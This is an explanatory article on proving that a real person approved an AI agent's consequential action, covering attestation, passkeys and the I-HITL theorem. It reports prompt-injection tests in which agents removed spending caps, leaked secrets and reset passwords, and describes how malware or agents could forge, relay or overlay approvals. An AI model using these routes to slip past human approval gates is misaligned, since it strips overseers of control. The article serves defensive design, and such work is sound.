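# Hardware-attested human presence: proving that a genuine device and a real person issued an oversight decision

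## What a proof of human approval has to show

Hardware-attested human presence gives a computer system evidence that a person, not a program, took a particular action. It combines a cryptographic key locked inside a chip, a physical act such as a touch or a fingerprint, and a signed statement from the manufacturer that the chip is genuine. Bank devices and office logins already use these parts, and AI agents have created a new use for them. Agents are programs built on language models that send email, move money or release software on someone's behalf, and many now have to stop before a consequential step and wait for permission. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval at run time.

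Suppose an agent has finished work on some software and asks to deploy build 4f2a to production, the live system that customers use. Company policy requires a particular reviewer to approve the deployment first. Minutes later, the deployment system receives the answer "approved".

The reviewer here is the *approver*, the person whose decision the policy requires. The deployment system is the *service*, which enforces the decision and has to check the evidence before it acts. The *host* is the computer or software between them that carries the request to the approver. Malware or the agent itself may control the host.

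An "approved" response does not show whether the reviewer or a script sent it. The code-hosting platform GitHub has a gate much like this one, where a deployment waits until a reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy". A short public script by hugo697, *Review pending deployments for a workflow run*, can send the same approval using only an access token that belongs to a required reviewer. Anyone who holds the token can use it from any machine, and Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that agents commonly inherit tokens left in a developer's environment. The response therefore shows only that a holder of the token replied. Organisations that deal with the public have the same problem. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that software clicking through a service may appear to be an ordinary logged-in customer.

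### Five claims inside one approval

An approval that the service can rely on bundles several claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

- the key behind the approval sits in genuine secure hardware, so that no program on the host has a copy (the hardware claim);
- someone made a physical gesture, such as a touch, when the device used that key (the gesture claim);
- the person who made the gesture is the enrolled approver (the identity claim);
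- the gesture concerned this decision, build 4f2a to production (the decision claim);
- the approver understood what they were agreeing to (the understanding claim).

Some of these claims can easily hold while others fail. If the reviewer leaves a security key (a small USB device that signs when someone touches it) in an unlocked laptop and a colleague taps it, the hardware and gesture claims hold but the identity claim fails. If the reviewer taps the key to sign in to a mailbox, but malware has substituted the deployment request, the right person has touched a genuine device but the decision claim is false. If the reviewer sees an accurate request for build 4f2a and taps in good faith, without knowing that the build deletes a table of customer data, only the understanding claim fails, but the build does the same damage as it would if the approval were fraudulent.

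### Why a password, a code or a click in the chat proves little

Services commonly accept evidence that somebody knows or has received a secret, but an agent on the host can often obtain the same secret.

A reviewer types the same password every time, so a program that has captured it once can send it again. For this reason, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), does not count passwords as resistant to replay.

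An emailed one-time code changes with each use, so an old code cannot simply be reused, but entering the code shows only that something read the mailbox. People often give their personal agents access to their email. Such an agent can request the deployment, read the code and submit it while the reviewer is away. NIST prohibits emailed codes for authentication but allows them for confirming an address or recovering an account.

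A code from an app on the reviewer's phone is harder for the agent to reach, but it contains no information about build 4f2a. The reviewer types it into a page on the host, and a compromised host can use it to approve a different request. NIST makes a similar point about fake websites, which can relay a typed code to the real site because nothing ties the code to one session. The app computes its codes from a secret, and if a copy of that secret is also on the host, the agent can compute the codes without the phone.

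A "yes" in the agent's own chat window is even weaker evidence of approval. The agent writes the question, so the reviewer may be agreeing to a false description, and the agent can also write to the channel that carries the answer.

Kodathala and colleagues trace these failures to misunderstanding what a second factor is. Two factors protect an account when having one does not help an attacker get the other. This depends much more on where each factor is kept and who can operate it than on whether it is something a person knows or has. A password and a code typed into the same phishing page amount to one factor against that phisher. In 2026 tests described in *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues confirmed that agents can get through approval steps that depend on channels the agents can reach. The approver needs something that the agent can neither copy nor operate, and cryptographic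 keys are the usual starting point.

### Keys, signatures and challenges

A *key pair* is two mathematically linked values: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner shares. A device can use the private key to compute a *digital signature* on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. If an attacker changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

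Signatures also provide evidence to outsiders, which matters more for approvals than for logins. An app that generates codes shares its secret with the service, so the service could have produced any valid code itself, and a log of valid codes should not convince an outsider. With signatures, the service holds only the public key, so an auditor who distrusts the service can still check that the approver's key signed the decision. The stored decision, signature and attestation evidence can then form an *approval record* that a third party can check later.

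Messages can be long, so in practice devices sign a *hash*, a short digest computed from the message. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, a small edit gives an unrelated one, and no one knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest. The digest of "deploy build 4f2a to production" can therefore stand in for the full request, and it differs from the digest of the same request for a test server.

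A valid signature may also be old. Say the reviewer approves build 4f2a on Monday and the team withdraws it on Tuesday. Malware that kept Monday's signature could send it again on Wednesday, which is a *replay* attack. The usual defence is a *challenge*, a fresh random value that the service generates and the device includes in what it signs. The service accepts each value only once. NIST requires these values to be at least 64 bits long.

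### Secure hardware and attestation

A signature shows that something with the private key produced it. If the key is a file on the host, the agent can read it. A *device key* avoids this because secure hardware inside the device generates the private key and does not release it. This hardware may be a *secure element*, a separate tamper-resistant chip like those in bank cards and hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys). It may also be a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, an isolated area of a phone's or computer's main processor that runs code beyond the reach of the ordinary operating system. Many PCs have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security coprocessor that can do a similar job. NIST counts a key as non-exportable only if the hardware withholds it from the host processor and the host cannot reprogram the hardware to extract it.

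Secure hardware stops an attacker from copying a key, but not from misusing it. Ganesan considers malware that runs on the agent's machine with the user's own privileges. It cannot extract a hardware-held key, but it can request a signature from the software that manages the key. This is the argument for requiring a physical act before each signature and for keeping the device key on a *trusted device*. Such a device is a phone, security key or hardware wallet that the design assumes is outside the attacker's control.

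A service receives only a public key, so it cannot tell from the key alone whether the private half is in a secure element or a file. *Attestation* lets it distinguish the two. An attestation is a signed statement about a key, a device or an app that can be traced to a manufacturer or platform vendor through a *certificate chain*. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The manufacturer publishes the public half of its root key and uses the private half to certify an attestation key inside the device, either directly or through one or more intermediate keys. When the reviewer's device generates a new device key, it signs the public half with the attestation key. The service then follows the signatures back to a root it already trusts.

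Breckenridge and colleagues explain that on Android phones, the last certificate in the chain records whether the key is in a TEE or a dedicated chip, which app created it, and whether the owner must authenticate for each use. Attestation can also cover whether the owner can take the key out. Many cryptocurrency wallets allow this by letting the owner write down a recovery phrase from which other software can rebuild the key. A key is *encumbered* if even its owner cannot export it or otherwise hand it to software to use alone.

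### Passkeys and WebAuthn

Most people know these ideas through *passkeys*, the keys that websites offer in place of passwords. Passkeys use the WebAuthn standard, whose third version was published in August 2026 by W3C, the web standards body, as *Web Authentication* (2026). At registration, the reviewer's device creates a key pair for one website and gives the site the public key, possibly with an attestation. At each later use, the site sends a challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the device signs a hash of this information, along with a short block of its own data.

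Two flags in that block matter for approvals. *User presence* is evidence that someone made a physical gesture, typically a touch, but it does not identify the person. *User verification* means that the device also checked locally, by PIN or biometric, that the person is enrolled on it.

A passkey for one site does not work on a look-alike because the browser, not the user, supplies the address. This is excellent protection against phishing, but it depends on the browser being uncompromised. Breckenridge and colleagues note that formal analyses of the wider FIDO2 protocol, which includes WebAuthn, do not extend their guarantees to compromised client machines. An approval channel for agents has to expect such machines.

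A passkey is not necessarily kept in secure hardware. W3C allows ordinary software on a general-purpose computer to hold the key, and allows backups that put the same key on several devices. NIST treats keys synced this way as inherently exportable. Kodathala and colleagues add that a passkey on the agent's own host gives no independence from the agent, even if it works well for logging in.

### What evidence can support each claim

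The hardware claim rests mainly on attestation, because without it the service cannot tell the reviewer's device key from one that the agent has just generated. Attestation in turn depends on the manufacturer having protected its signing keys and on the service's own checks when it enrolls the device.

The user presence flag supports the gesture claim only if the hardware claim is already established. The device sets the flag, and software imitating the device can set the same flag without anyone touching anything. NIST requires the authenticator itself to establish that the person responded to each request, for instance by pressing a button, to make it harder for malware on the computer to use the authenticator without the owner's knowledge.

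The identity claim requires both user verification and sound enrollment. The local check shows that whoever acted could unlock the key, but W3C states that this does not give the service a concrete identification of the user. Repeated checks indicate the same user each time, but that "user" may be several people if colleagues have enrolled their fingerprints on one device or share its PIN. Enrollment has to link the device to the named reviewer, because that is when someone establishes whose device it is. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this link as a setup assumption, which their protocol does not prove.

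The decision claim requires a signature over the exact request. If the signed data include the digest of "deploy build 4f2a to production", nobody can move the signature to another build, whereas a login signature over a random challenge would fit any action. The reviewer must also have seen the request, and the evidence for this is weaker. A button press by itself shows that a person agreed, but not what they agreed to. Passkey devices sign the challenge without displaying it, so the reviewer sees whatever the page shows, and a compromised host can show a harmless request while the device signs another. Kodathala and colleagues therefore distinguish between verifying that the approver's device signed a given digest, which anyone with the public key can do, and concluding that the approver saw the matching request, which also requires that the software displayed the request correctly. A *trusted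 display*, a screen on which the attacker cannot show a false request, would give the service grounds for the second conclusion.

A signature cannot prove that the reviewer understood the request. Under W3C's definition, user consent "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and a gesture is a common way to indicate consent, but it does not prove it. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude from their model whether the person engages with a request or rubber-stamps it. A reviewer who studies the changes in build 4f2a for an hour and one who taps without reading produce signatures that no verifier can tell apart. To learn which of them approved the deployment, an auditor has to look outside the device, perhaps at the reviewer's comments on the build or at how often that reviewer refuses requests.

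## Deciding what the approval must withstand

The strength of an approval as evidence depends on the attacker. A touch on a security key stops a thief who has only the reviewer's password, but not malware that shows the reviewer a false request. Before choosing hardware, a designer therefore has to decide whether to trust the host and the approver, and whether the attacker might physically tamper with the device.

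### Choosing the attacker

Login standards generally treat the host as trusted. The FIDO Alliance (2022), the industry group behind FIDO2, assumes in its security reference that software on the user's device acts as "trustworthy agents of the user". It accepts that its guarantees are very limited if the device runs malicious software. As protection, it suggests transaction confirmation, in which the authenticator itself displays what the user is agreeing to.

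AI agents make it risky to assume that the host can be trusted. Breckenridge and colleagues tested ten small and medium-sized models released between April and July 2026 by hiding malicious instructions in emails or in a GitHub issue. They ran each attack 50 times per model. In one attack, an agent whose only task was to summarise email removed its own $10 spending cap on a cryptocurrency wallet, using a code that the wallet provider had emailed to the owner. That attack and another, in which a coding agent published a secret from a file it was not allowed to read, each worked at least once against seven of the ten models. A third, which reset the user's Amazon password, worked against five. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models.

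The agents in these tests used only the tools that the researchers had given them, but Breckenridge and colleagues design for a worse case, in which the attacker controls the entire host. They point out that agents have already escaped from sandboxes and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. A design that withstands such an attacker does not depend on anyone tracking which tools an agent has.

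Kodathala and colleagues also treat the agent as fully hostile. It may flood the approver with requests, split one action into several smaller ones or change the details after approval. They trust the user's phone and the gateway that carries out approved actions, and they assume the approver is honest but perhaps inattentive. Both groups assume at least one device is outside the attacker's control, and both designs fail if that device is compromised.

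Whether to trust the approver is a separate decision. An honest approver follows the procedure and does not reveal secrets to the host. A *delegating approver* tries to let software approve on their behalf, perhaps to save effort or to be able to blame the AI later. NIST notes that account holders sometimes collude with attackers and that authentication can do almost nothing about it. An approval channel can do a little more, because it only has to ensure that a person acts each time.

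Physical tampering matters less when the attacker is a remote agent. The FIDO Alliance separates attacks that take almost no effort to repeat on another victim from those that need manual work on each person or device. Its certification levels follow a similar progression. Level 2 of the *Security Certification* scheme covers malware and a compromised operating system, while *Authenticator Level 3+* covers attackers who open the chip and work on the silicon with professional equipment for weeks or months. An approver who delegates their approvals has the device in their hands for as long as they like, so a designer who does not trust the approver should consider some physical attacks even if every other attacker is remote.

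### Parties, channels and goals

Breckenridge and colleagues call their goal *inalienable human-in-the-loop*, or I-HITL. Their model includes the approver (H, for human), the host (P, for platform), the service (S) and, optionally, a trusted device (T). The approver can communicate with the host and the trusted device, but never directly with the service.

Each channel runs in one direction and has one of four labels:

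| Label | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker interfere with their content? |
|---|---|---|
| insecure (ins) | yes | yes, by altering messages or inserting new ones |
| authentic (auth) | yes | no |
| confidential (conf) | no | only by inserting messages of its own |
| secure (sec) | no | no |

The attacker can also drop or delay messages on any channel. No protocol in this model can guarantee that an approval arrives, so a compromised host can always block an urgent deployment that the reviewer has approved.

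An approval protocol has three parts. *Enroll* gives the service a verification key, vk. *Approve* takes a message m, such as "deploy build 4f2a to production", and gives the service a proof, π. *Verify* checks the proof against the key and the message. A good protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol, the attacker only listens and the approver says yes, the service accepts the approval. This rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects everything.
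- **Approval binding:** if the attacker can produce a proof that the service would accept for m, the approver must have received a request for m and approved it. In symbols, Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 implies H.Approved(m) = 1.

Approval binding has to hold when the attacker chooses the host's program, starts as many approval sessions as it likes, and decides which requests the approver accepts. If a reviewer approves a hundred test deployments at the attacker's prompting, those approvals must not help the attacker deploy build 4f2a to production. The attacker is also active during enrollment, so a protocol fails if the agent can enroll a key of its own.

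The definition does not cover replay. A designer who wants a fresh decision each time can put a challenge in the message, as in "deploy build 4f2a to production, request 8813".

### Why no protocol works through a compromised host alone

Many approval systems have no trusted device, so everything between the approver and the service passes through the host. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no such protocol can be both complete and approval-binding. They adapt an argument from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), which covers problems such as banking and voting through an infected computer.

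The proof supposes that a complete protocol exists and then shows how malware on the host defeats it:

1. The malware runs the host's normal program together with a copy of the approver's part of the protocol. It can do this because the protocol prescribes what the approver does, and the approver starts with no secret.
2. During enrollment, the malware sends the copy everything meant for the reviewer and passes the copy's answers to the service. If the protocol asks the reviewer to choose a password, the copy chooses one.
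3. The malware requests approval for build 4f2a and tells the copy to say yes.
4. The service receives exactly what it would have received from a real reviewer who approved the build. By completeness, it must accept.

The real reviewer has never seen the request, so H.Approved(m) = 0 and approval binding fails. Making the reviewer's task more complicated does not help, because the copy can do the same calculations. The theorem therefore holds even for a reviewer who can do cryptography in their head.

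The proof would not apply to a puzzle that only people could solve, since malware could not run the copy. CAPTCHAs were meant to be such puzzles, but they now offer little protection. Breckenridge and colleagues stopped 23 of their 500 password-reset runs at a CAPTCHA to comply with Amazon's terms of service, but expected the agent could have solved each CAPTCHA.

### What a trusted device has to add

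A trusted device helps only if the attacker can impersonate neither the approver to the device nor the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues turn this into an exact condition on the device's four channels. Writing ℓ(A→B) for the label of the channel from A to B, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these hold:

- **(i) between approver and device:** ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}
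- **(ii) between service and device:** ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

The device must either show the approver something the attacker cannot read or receive something from the approver that the attacker cannot forge. It must also either receive something from the service that the attacker cannot read or send the service something the attacker cannot forge.

Condition (i) is necessary because, without it, the attacker can read everything the device shows the reviewer and forge everything the reviewer sends back. The attacker can then intercept the device's messages, give them to a simulated reviewer and return its answers, so the genuine device signs a decision that no person made.

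If condition (ii) fails, the attacker can simulate both the reviewer and the device, without needing the genuine device. The service enrolls a key that the attacker's simulated device generated and then checks signatures against that key, so the security of the reviewer's real device doesn't help.

An accurate display is not enough to satisfy condition (i). Malware on a phone might be unable to show a false request but still able to read the screen and operate the "approve" button. The reviewer would then see an accurate request for build 4f2a, but the malware could approve it before the reviewer had decided.

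### Enrolling the reviewer's device

To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues construct two enrollment procedures and two approval procedures. Either enrollment procedure works with either approval procedure, as long as the required channels are available.

In **enrollment by authentic key**, the device generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key, vk, to the service over an authentic channel. The host may read vk but cannot replace it with the agent's key. For example, the reviewer could take the device to the company's security desk, where an employee copies vk from its screen. Attestation can authenticate vk remotely.

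**Enrollment by confidential key** uses a confidential channel from the service to the device:

1. The service creates a temporary key pair, sk′ and vk′, and sends the private half, sk′, to the device where the attacker cannot read it.
2. The device creates its own permanent key pair, signs the public half, vk, with sk′, and sends the result through the host.
3. The service checks the signature with vk′ and, if it matches, enrolls vk.

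Here the agent can substitute its own public key on the way to the service, but it cannot sign that key with sk′. It can also send the device its own temporary keys, since a confidential channel allows insertions. The device then signs its genuine vk with those keys too, but this doesn't help the agent because the service checks only against vk′. The procedure depends on keeping sk′ from the host. A sealed letter containing a code for the device to scan might do this, but a QR code displayed on the reviewer's laptop would expose sk′ to the malware.

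### Approving build 4f2a

**Approval by message** uses an authentic channel from the reviewer to the device. The service sends the request through the host, which displays "deploy build 4f2a to production". If the reviewer agrees, they enter that message on the device's own keypad. The device signs exactly what they entered, and the service checks the signature against the deployment it is about to carry out.

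The host's screen can show false information without breaking approval binding. If malware makes it display "deploy build 4f2a to test", the reviewer enters those words, the device signs them, and the service rejects the signature for production. The attack causes confusion and delay, but no unauthorised deployment.

Few people want to type every decision in full. A simpler device displays the message and has the reviewer press a button to approve it. The press conveys nothing but agreement, so Breckenridge and colleagues count a button as an authentic channel for the whole message only when it comes with a trusted display.

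**Approval by code** uses a confidential channel from the device to the reviewer, and the reviewer can answer on the compromised host:

1. The service sends the request for build 4f2a to the device through the host.
2. The device generates a fresh code, say 739201, stores it with the request and shows both to the reviewer.
3. If the reviewer agrees, they type the request and the code into the host, which passes them to the device.
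4. The device signs the request only if the pair matches its stored record.

If the malware asks the device to approve build 9c01 instead, the device shows "build 9c01" with a new code. The reviewer refuses to type the code, so the malware never obtains it. The malware could also show the reviewer a fake request for build 4f2a with a made-up code. The reviewer might type that code, but it matches nothing in the device's records.

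This argument assumes that an attacker can replace the request and its code together but can't edit part of the message, which may not be true of a real screen. If malware could cover the words "build 9c01" with "build 4f2a" while leaving the genuine code visible, the reviewer would intend to approve 4f2a but type the code for 9c01, which the malware could then use. A designer who relies on a private but otherwise untrusted screen has to rule out this partial overlay.

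Basin and colleagues had already described a similar protocol, in which the user types a message into the computer and a small device displays the message with a code computed from a key it shares with the server. The user checks the message and copies the code into the computer. The server can then verify that the message came from the user, even though the computer has read everything. More generally, they identify every arrangement of human, device, computer and server that allows secure communication.

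Breckenridge and colleagues add three things to that foundation. First, their theorem labels each of the device's channels separately, so it can distinguish a private screen from an unforgeable button. Basin and colleagues treat every channel that avoids the computer as fully secure, and they left open what happens when the channel between person and device is authentic but not confidential. Second, the device and the server share keys from the start in the 2015 model. Without that assumption, enrollment and evidence of where the key came from become part of the problem. Third, the new protocols produce a proof that outsiders can check, and the analysis covers approvers who want to delegate.

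### Weak and strong guarantees

In the model, H is always honest, because any physical act by which a person approves m counts as human approval. Delegation therefore weakens the channels rather than making H dishonest. For example, if the reviewer copies the device's recovery phrase to the agent, the agent can sign as the device. The channel from device to service, which was authentic while the reviewer kept the phrase private, becomes insecure, and condition (ii) fails.

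A system gives *weak I-HITL* if it meets the theorem's conditions only when the approver is honest. It gives *strong I-HITL* if it meets them however the approver behaves. The way the device manages its key often decides which guarantee is possible:

| Device key | Honest approver | Delegating approver |
|---|---|---|
| no attestation | condition (ii) fails | condition (ii) fails |
| attested, but the owner can export it | condition (ii) holds | condition (ii) fails |
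| attested and encumbered | condition (ii) holds | condition (ii) holds |

An approver can also delegate without exporting the key, by registering a second authenticator that the agent controls, mirroring a private screen to the host or turning off a setting that requires a fingerprint for every signature. A strong guarantee requires that the approver cannot use any of these methods to undermine the protections it relies on. The service also needs evidence of this, so Breckenridge and colleagues count only the channel properties that a verifier can confirm. They built a prototype, Countersign, to show that phones and hardware wallets can provide such evidence.

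The right guarantee depends on whom the approval protects. A weak guarantee may be enough for someone protecting their own wallet, who gains little by bypassing the safeguard. A company that requires human review before each production deployment has more reason to want a strong one, because the rule constrains the reviewer, who may be tired, rushed or keen to let the agent proceed.

Even strong I-HITL does not make the reviewer careful. They can ask the agent what to do about every request and press the button accordingly, and each press still counts as an approval in the model. But they can no longer claim that software approved the deployment without them. They could also hand the device to a colleague, since the guarantee only covers delegation to software. Preventing that would require a biometric check at every approval.

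### Testing the assumptions

The impossibility proof assumes that the approver and the service share no secret beforehand. Basin and colleagues show that this assumption matters, because a person who already shares two secret values with a server can securely communicate one by sending the other, even through a compromised computer. For example, the service could mail the reviewer a sheet that pairs "approve 4f2a for production" with the code 7730. The reviewer could then type 7730 into the host, and malware that had never seen the sheet could not produce the code in advance or use it for another build.

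This exception has limited practical value. Each code works only once, and the service has to anticipate every decision when it prints the sheet. A general-purpose code for "the reviewer approves" would be inadequate because the host could attach it to any build. Like codes from an authenticator app, the printed codes also prove nothing to an outside auditor. Basin and colleagues regard such protocols as marginal and treat a code sheet as a kind of trusted device, since it also lets information bypass the compromised computer.

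The assumption that the service is honest is harder to satisfy. If the agent has administrator rights on the deployment system, it can release build 4f2a without asking anyone. An insider might also help the attacker, and NIST gives the example of a support employee who colludes to open customers' accounts. Breckenridge and colleagues identify an open problem in the infrastructure that runs frontier models, where an agent may be able to control the gate meant to oversee it. They suggest starting with a local service isolated from the agent, for instance inside a hardware enclave.

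An honest service can still reach a bad result through genuine approvals. Suppose the reviewer approves a database backup and then build 4f2a, which deletes an old table. A compromised host could withhold the first approval and deliver the second. Approval binding holds for each, but the company loses its data. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such sequences to the application, so the designer has to put any dependency between approvals into the signed request or have the service enforce the order.

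They also assume that an agent cannot physically operate the device. A determined approver could build a machine to press the button, but would then struggle to claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge.

Finally, the proofs use *symbolic* cryptography, which assumes that an attacker can never forge a signature or guess a fresh secret. This assumption is reasonable for modern signature schemes, but less so for a code short enough to type. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so an agent that could make 100,000 independent guesses would have almost a 10% chance of being right at least once. Approval by code therefore needs longer codes or a strict limit on failed attempts, counted across requests so that the agent cannot reset the limit by starting a new request.

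## Enrolling a genuine device and its owner

A signature approving build 4f2a is useful only if the service has good reason to believe that the signing key belongs to the reviewer. Enrollment provides that reason by linking the key to a genuine device and the device to a named person. Attestation helps with the first link. A white paper from the FIDO Alliance (2024) describes attestation's core function as verifying the origin and integrity of devices and their authentication material. Attestation does not identify the owner, so a company that checks every certificate correctly can still enroll an attacker's phone under the reviewer's name.

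### The procedure in order

The steps below follow WebAuthn. Phone and wallet apps exchange different messages but keep much the same order.

1. **The service issues a challenge.** It generates a random value on its own server, stores it and accepts it only for this enrollment. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes.
2. **The device generates a key pair.** The reviewer makes a gesture, and the secure hardware creates the keys and retains the private half.
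3. **The device returns the public key with an attestation.** In WebAuthn's "packed" format, the authenticator data (authData) hold the new public key, a code for the device model and the user presence and user verification flags. The client data hold the challenge and the site's address. The device's attestation key signs both: σ = Sign(sk_att, authData ‖ SHA-256(clientData)), where ‖ means joining the two end to end.
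4. **The service checks the evidence.** It compares the challenge and address with the ones it expects, verifies σ, follows the certificate chain to a root it already trusts and confirms that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain.
5. **The service applies its own policy.** It might require an approved model and a key that the hardware generated itself, will not export and uses only after user verification.
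6. **The service links the key to a named person.** It confirms that nobody has already registered the key, then stores the key, the attestation and a note of how it established who owns the device.

A service must request an attestation to receive one, because WebAuthn's default setting, "none", makes the browser remove any manufacturer's attestation before passing the response on. An approval service should request "direct", or "enterprise" if it needs to recognise individual devices. These settings are only preferences, and the device may return something else. Lundberg, one of the standard's editors, noted in a GitHub discussion that a device may answer a request for enterprise attestation with an ordinary one. The service therefore has to check what it received.

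Some attestations provide no evidence that a device is genuine. In *self attestation*, the device signs with the new private key instead of a manufacturer's key, so a script that generates its own key can produce an equally valid signature. W3C allows services to register such keys but warns that they come with no guarantee about the authenticator. That may be acceptable for a shopping account, but an approval service should refuse them.

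Except with self attestation, a WebAuthn registration contains no signature by the new private key, so it does not directly prove that the person registering holds that key. W3C warns that someone who has learned a victim's public key and credential ID could try to register them under a different account. If one key were registered under two names, an auditor could not tell who approved the deployment. The duplicate check in step 6 guards against this, and the service can also ask the device to sign a second challenge before activating the key.

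### FIDO2 security keys

A security key's attestation identifies the key's model by a 16-byte code called the AAGUID. The service can look up this code in the FIDO Metadata Service, a directory of authenticator models, to learn how that model protects its private keys and which root certificate to expect. If the attestation certificate also contains an AAGUID, W3C requires the service to check that the two match. The attestation certificate may also include a firmware number that rises with each release, so the service can refuse devices that lack a particular fix.

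Ordinary attestation does not distinguish one unit from another, because manufacturers install the same attestation key in a whole batch. The reviewer's security key and one an attacker bought in the same shop may therefore present the same certificate.

*Enterprise attestation* removes this ambiguity by adding a serial number, which must be unique among units of the model and survive a factory reset. A company can record the number when it hands the device to the reviewer, then refuse to enroll any other device under the reviewer's name. The browser may pass the serial number to a site only if the browser's or the device's configuration permits it for that site. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes an increase from 2 to 16 permitted sites on its YubiKeys, so that a customer can cover separate test and production systems or several login providers. Yubico's cheaper Security Key line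 supports enterprise attestation only in its enterprise edition. The company's FIPS-certified keys, which some government buyers need, remain on older firmware and so keep the limit of two sites.

### Android phones

Early versions of Android gave services no reliable way to learn where a key was stored. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* explains that the system's key-storage software accepted whatever the driver beneath it reported. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation to fix this. According to A-SIT Plus's developer documentation, an app first requests a key with particular properties, such as an algorithm and a rule that the owner must authenticate. It then passes the service's challenge to the secure hardware, which returns a certificate describing the key, the app and the phone's state at startup.

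A service can misread this certificate in several ways, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns about most of them:

- **Checking on the phone.** A compromised phone could falsify the result, so the service has to validate the certificates on a separate server.
- **Accepting any root.** Older phones without attestation hardware sign with a key that appears in Android's public source code. Anyone can use that key to make a well-formed chain, so only a chain ending at Google's root shows that Google considers the hardware secure.
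- **Reading the wrong certificate.** An attacker can have a genuine phone attest to key A and then use key A to sign a certificate for key B, a software key, with a false description attached. The chain still leads to Google. Google tells services to trust only the description nearest the root, which here concerns key A, and the service should then notice that someone is trying to enroll key B.
- **Mixing up two lists.** The certificate separates properties that the secure hardware enforces from those that Android enforces. W3C tells services that want only keys from a trusted execution environment to rely on the hardware list alone. That list should also show that the phone generated the key, because an imported key may have a copy elsewhere.

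In February 2026, Google began issuing certificates under a new root. From April 10, phones that receive their attestation keys over the network were due to use only that root. Older phones, whose makers installed the keys at the factory, stay on the old one. A service therefore needs to trust both roots to accept genuine phones of both kinds. Google advises against fetching the list of trusted roots at run time, because anyone who tampered with the download could add their own root.

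Factory-installed keys also made revocation clumsy. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key supplied by Google, which Google might later need to revoke. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only the newer network method, which lets Google revoke a single phone's key. With either method, the service should check every certificate in the chain against Google's published revocation list. Google says it usually adds a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, so a stolen key can pass this check until it is listed.

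Key attestation describes the phone as it was when it created the key. For more recent evidence, an app can request a signed verdict from Google's Play Integrity service. Breckenridge and colleagues use this verdict to check that the phone is a certified device with a locked bootloader, an unmodified system and recent security patches, and that the app matches the version on Google Play. They tie the verdict and the key attestation to the same challenge, so an attacker cannot reuse an old verdict. A cautious designer could also include a hash of the new public key in the verdict request, so that the genuine app has to specify the key it is enrolling.

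### iPhones and Macs

Apple's equivalent for apps is App Attest. The app requests a key in the Secure Enclave, the isolated security processor in Apple devices, and gets a certificate for it that chains to Apple's root. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the service's checks in order. The service computes SHA-256(authData ‖ SHA-256(challenge)) and compares the result with a value in the certificate, which ties the certificate to this enrollment. It then confirms that the attestation is for the service's own app, that the key's usage counter is zero, and that the key comes from Apple's production rather than test environment.

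Apple's current instructions add two fields, the app's version and how the user obtained it. In the second field, for example, 4 means the App Store and 3 means a build signed with a developer's identity. A company could accept only the version it distributes, which would keep out a development build that skips the approval screen.

App Attest leaves out two facts that an Android phone can supply. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that it does not cover the operating system, so the service has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone. An App Attest key also cannot require Face ID or a fingerprint before each use. To work around this, their app creates a second Secure Enclave key that does require a biometric, and signs its public half with the App Attest key. The service then knows that the genuine app created the second key, but must trust the app that the key requires a biometric.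 On Android, the hardware attests to that requirement directly.

Apple also offers a way to detect devices that serve many attackers at once. Each attestation includes a receipt, which the service can exchange for a fraud metric. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the metric is an approximate count of the different keys that a device has attested over 30 days. The count should be very low for a reviewer who enrolls once and high for a compromised phone that supplies attestations to many modified apps.

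App Attest reached Macs with macOS 27. Mac certificates include an extra value, and Apple tells services to trust the key only if that value matches the one for a Mac with its main system protections switched on. On the Apple Developer Forums' *App Attest & DeviceCheck* page, one developer asked whether the Secure Enclave enforces these settings or macOS only reports them when it attests the key. Apple's validation instructions do not answer this. According to a reply in another developer discussion, *AppAttest for MacOS27*, the key belongs to the app's main program and extensions cannot use it. Even a genuine, attested app is not independent of an agent that runs on the same Mac.

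### The TPM in a PC

Every TPM that supports WebAuthn attestation has an *endorsement key* unique to the chip. Because that key would identify the computer to any service that saw it, the TPM uses it only with a trusted third party called an attestation CA. The CA issues certificates for separate attestation identity keys, and the TPM uses one of these to sign a statement about the reviewer's new key.

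That statement contains a digest of the new key's public details and a hash of the registration data. The service recomputes both. It also checks for a fixed marker that identifies the structure as TPM-generated, so that it does not mistake other signed data for an attestation.

A valid result shows that a TPM holds the key, but not which program requested the key or whether anyone was at the keyboard. The chip has no screen or button of its own. The larger problem for approvals is that the TPM is usually inside the host.

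Ganesan proposes a common scale so that services do not have to interpret each vendor's format. It runs from AL0, for keys in ordinary software, to AL3, for keys in an environment that also isolates the agent's code. A TPM, the Secure Enclave and Android's dedicated StrongBox chip all rate AL2. The scale helps compare how well agents protect their own credentials, but it does not record whether the hardware is separate from the agent. The TPM in the agent's laptop and the StrongBox chip in the reviewer's phone get the same rating, although only the phone could serve as a trusted device.

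### Ledger's endorsement key

Ledger's hardware wallets run small apps on a secure element. Breckenridge and colleagues describe how the device's operating system can generate an endorsement key there. Apps cannot access this key, but they can request signatures from the operating system, which binds each signature to the app that requested it.

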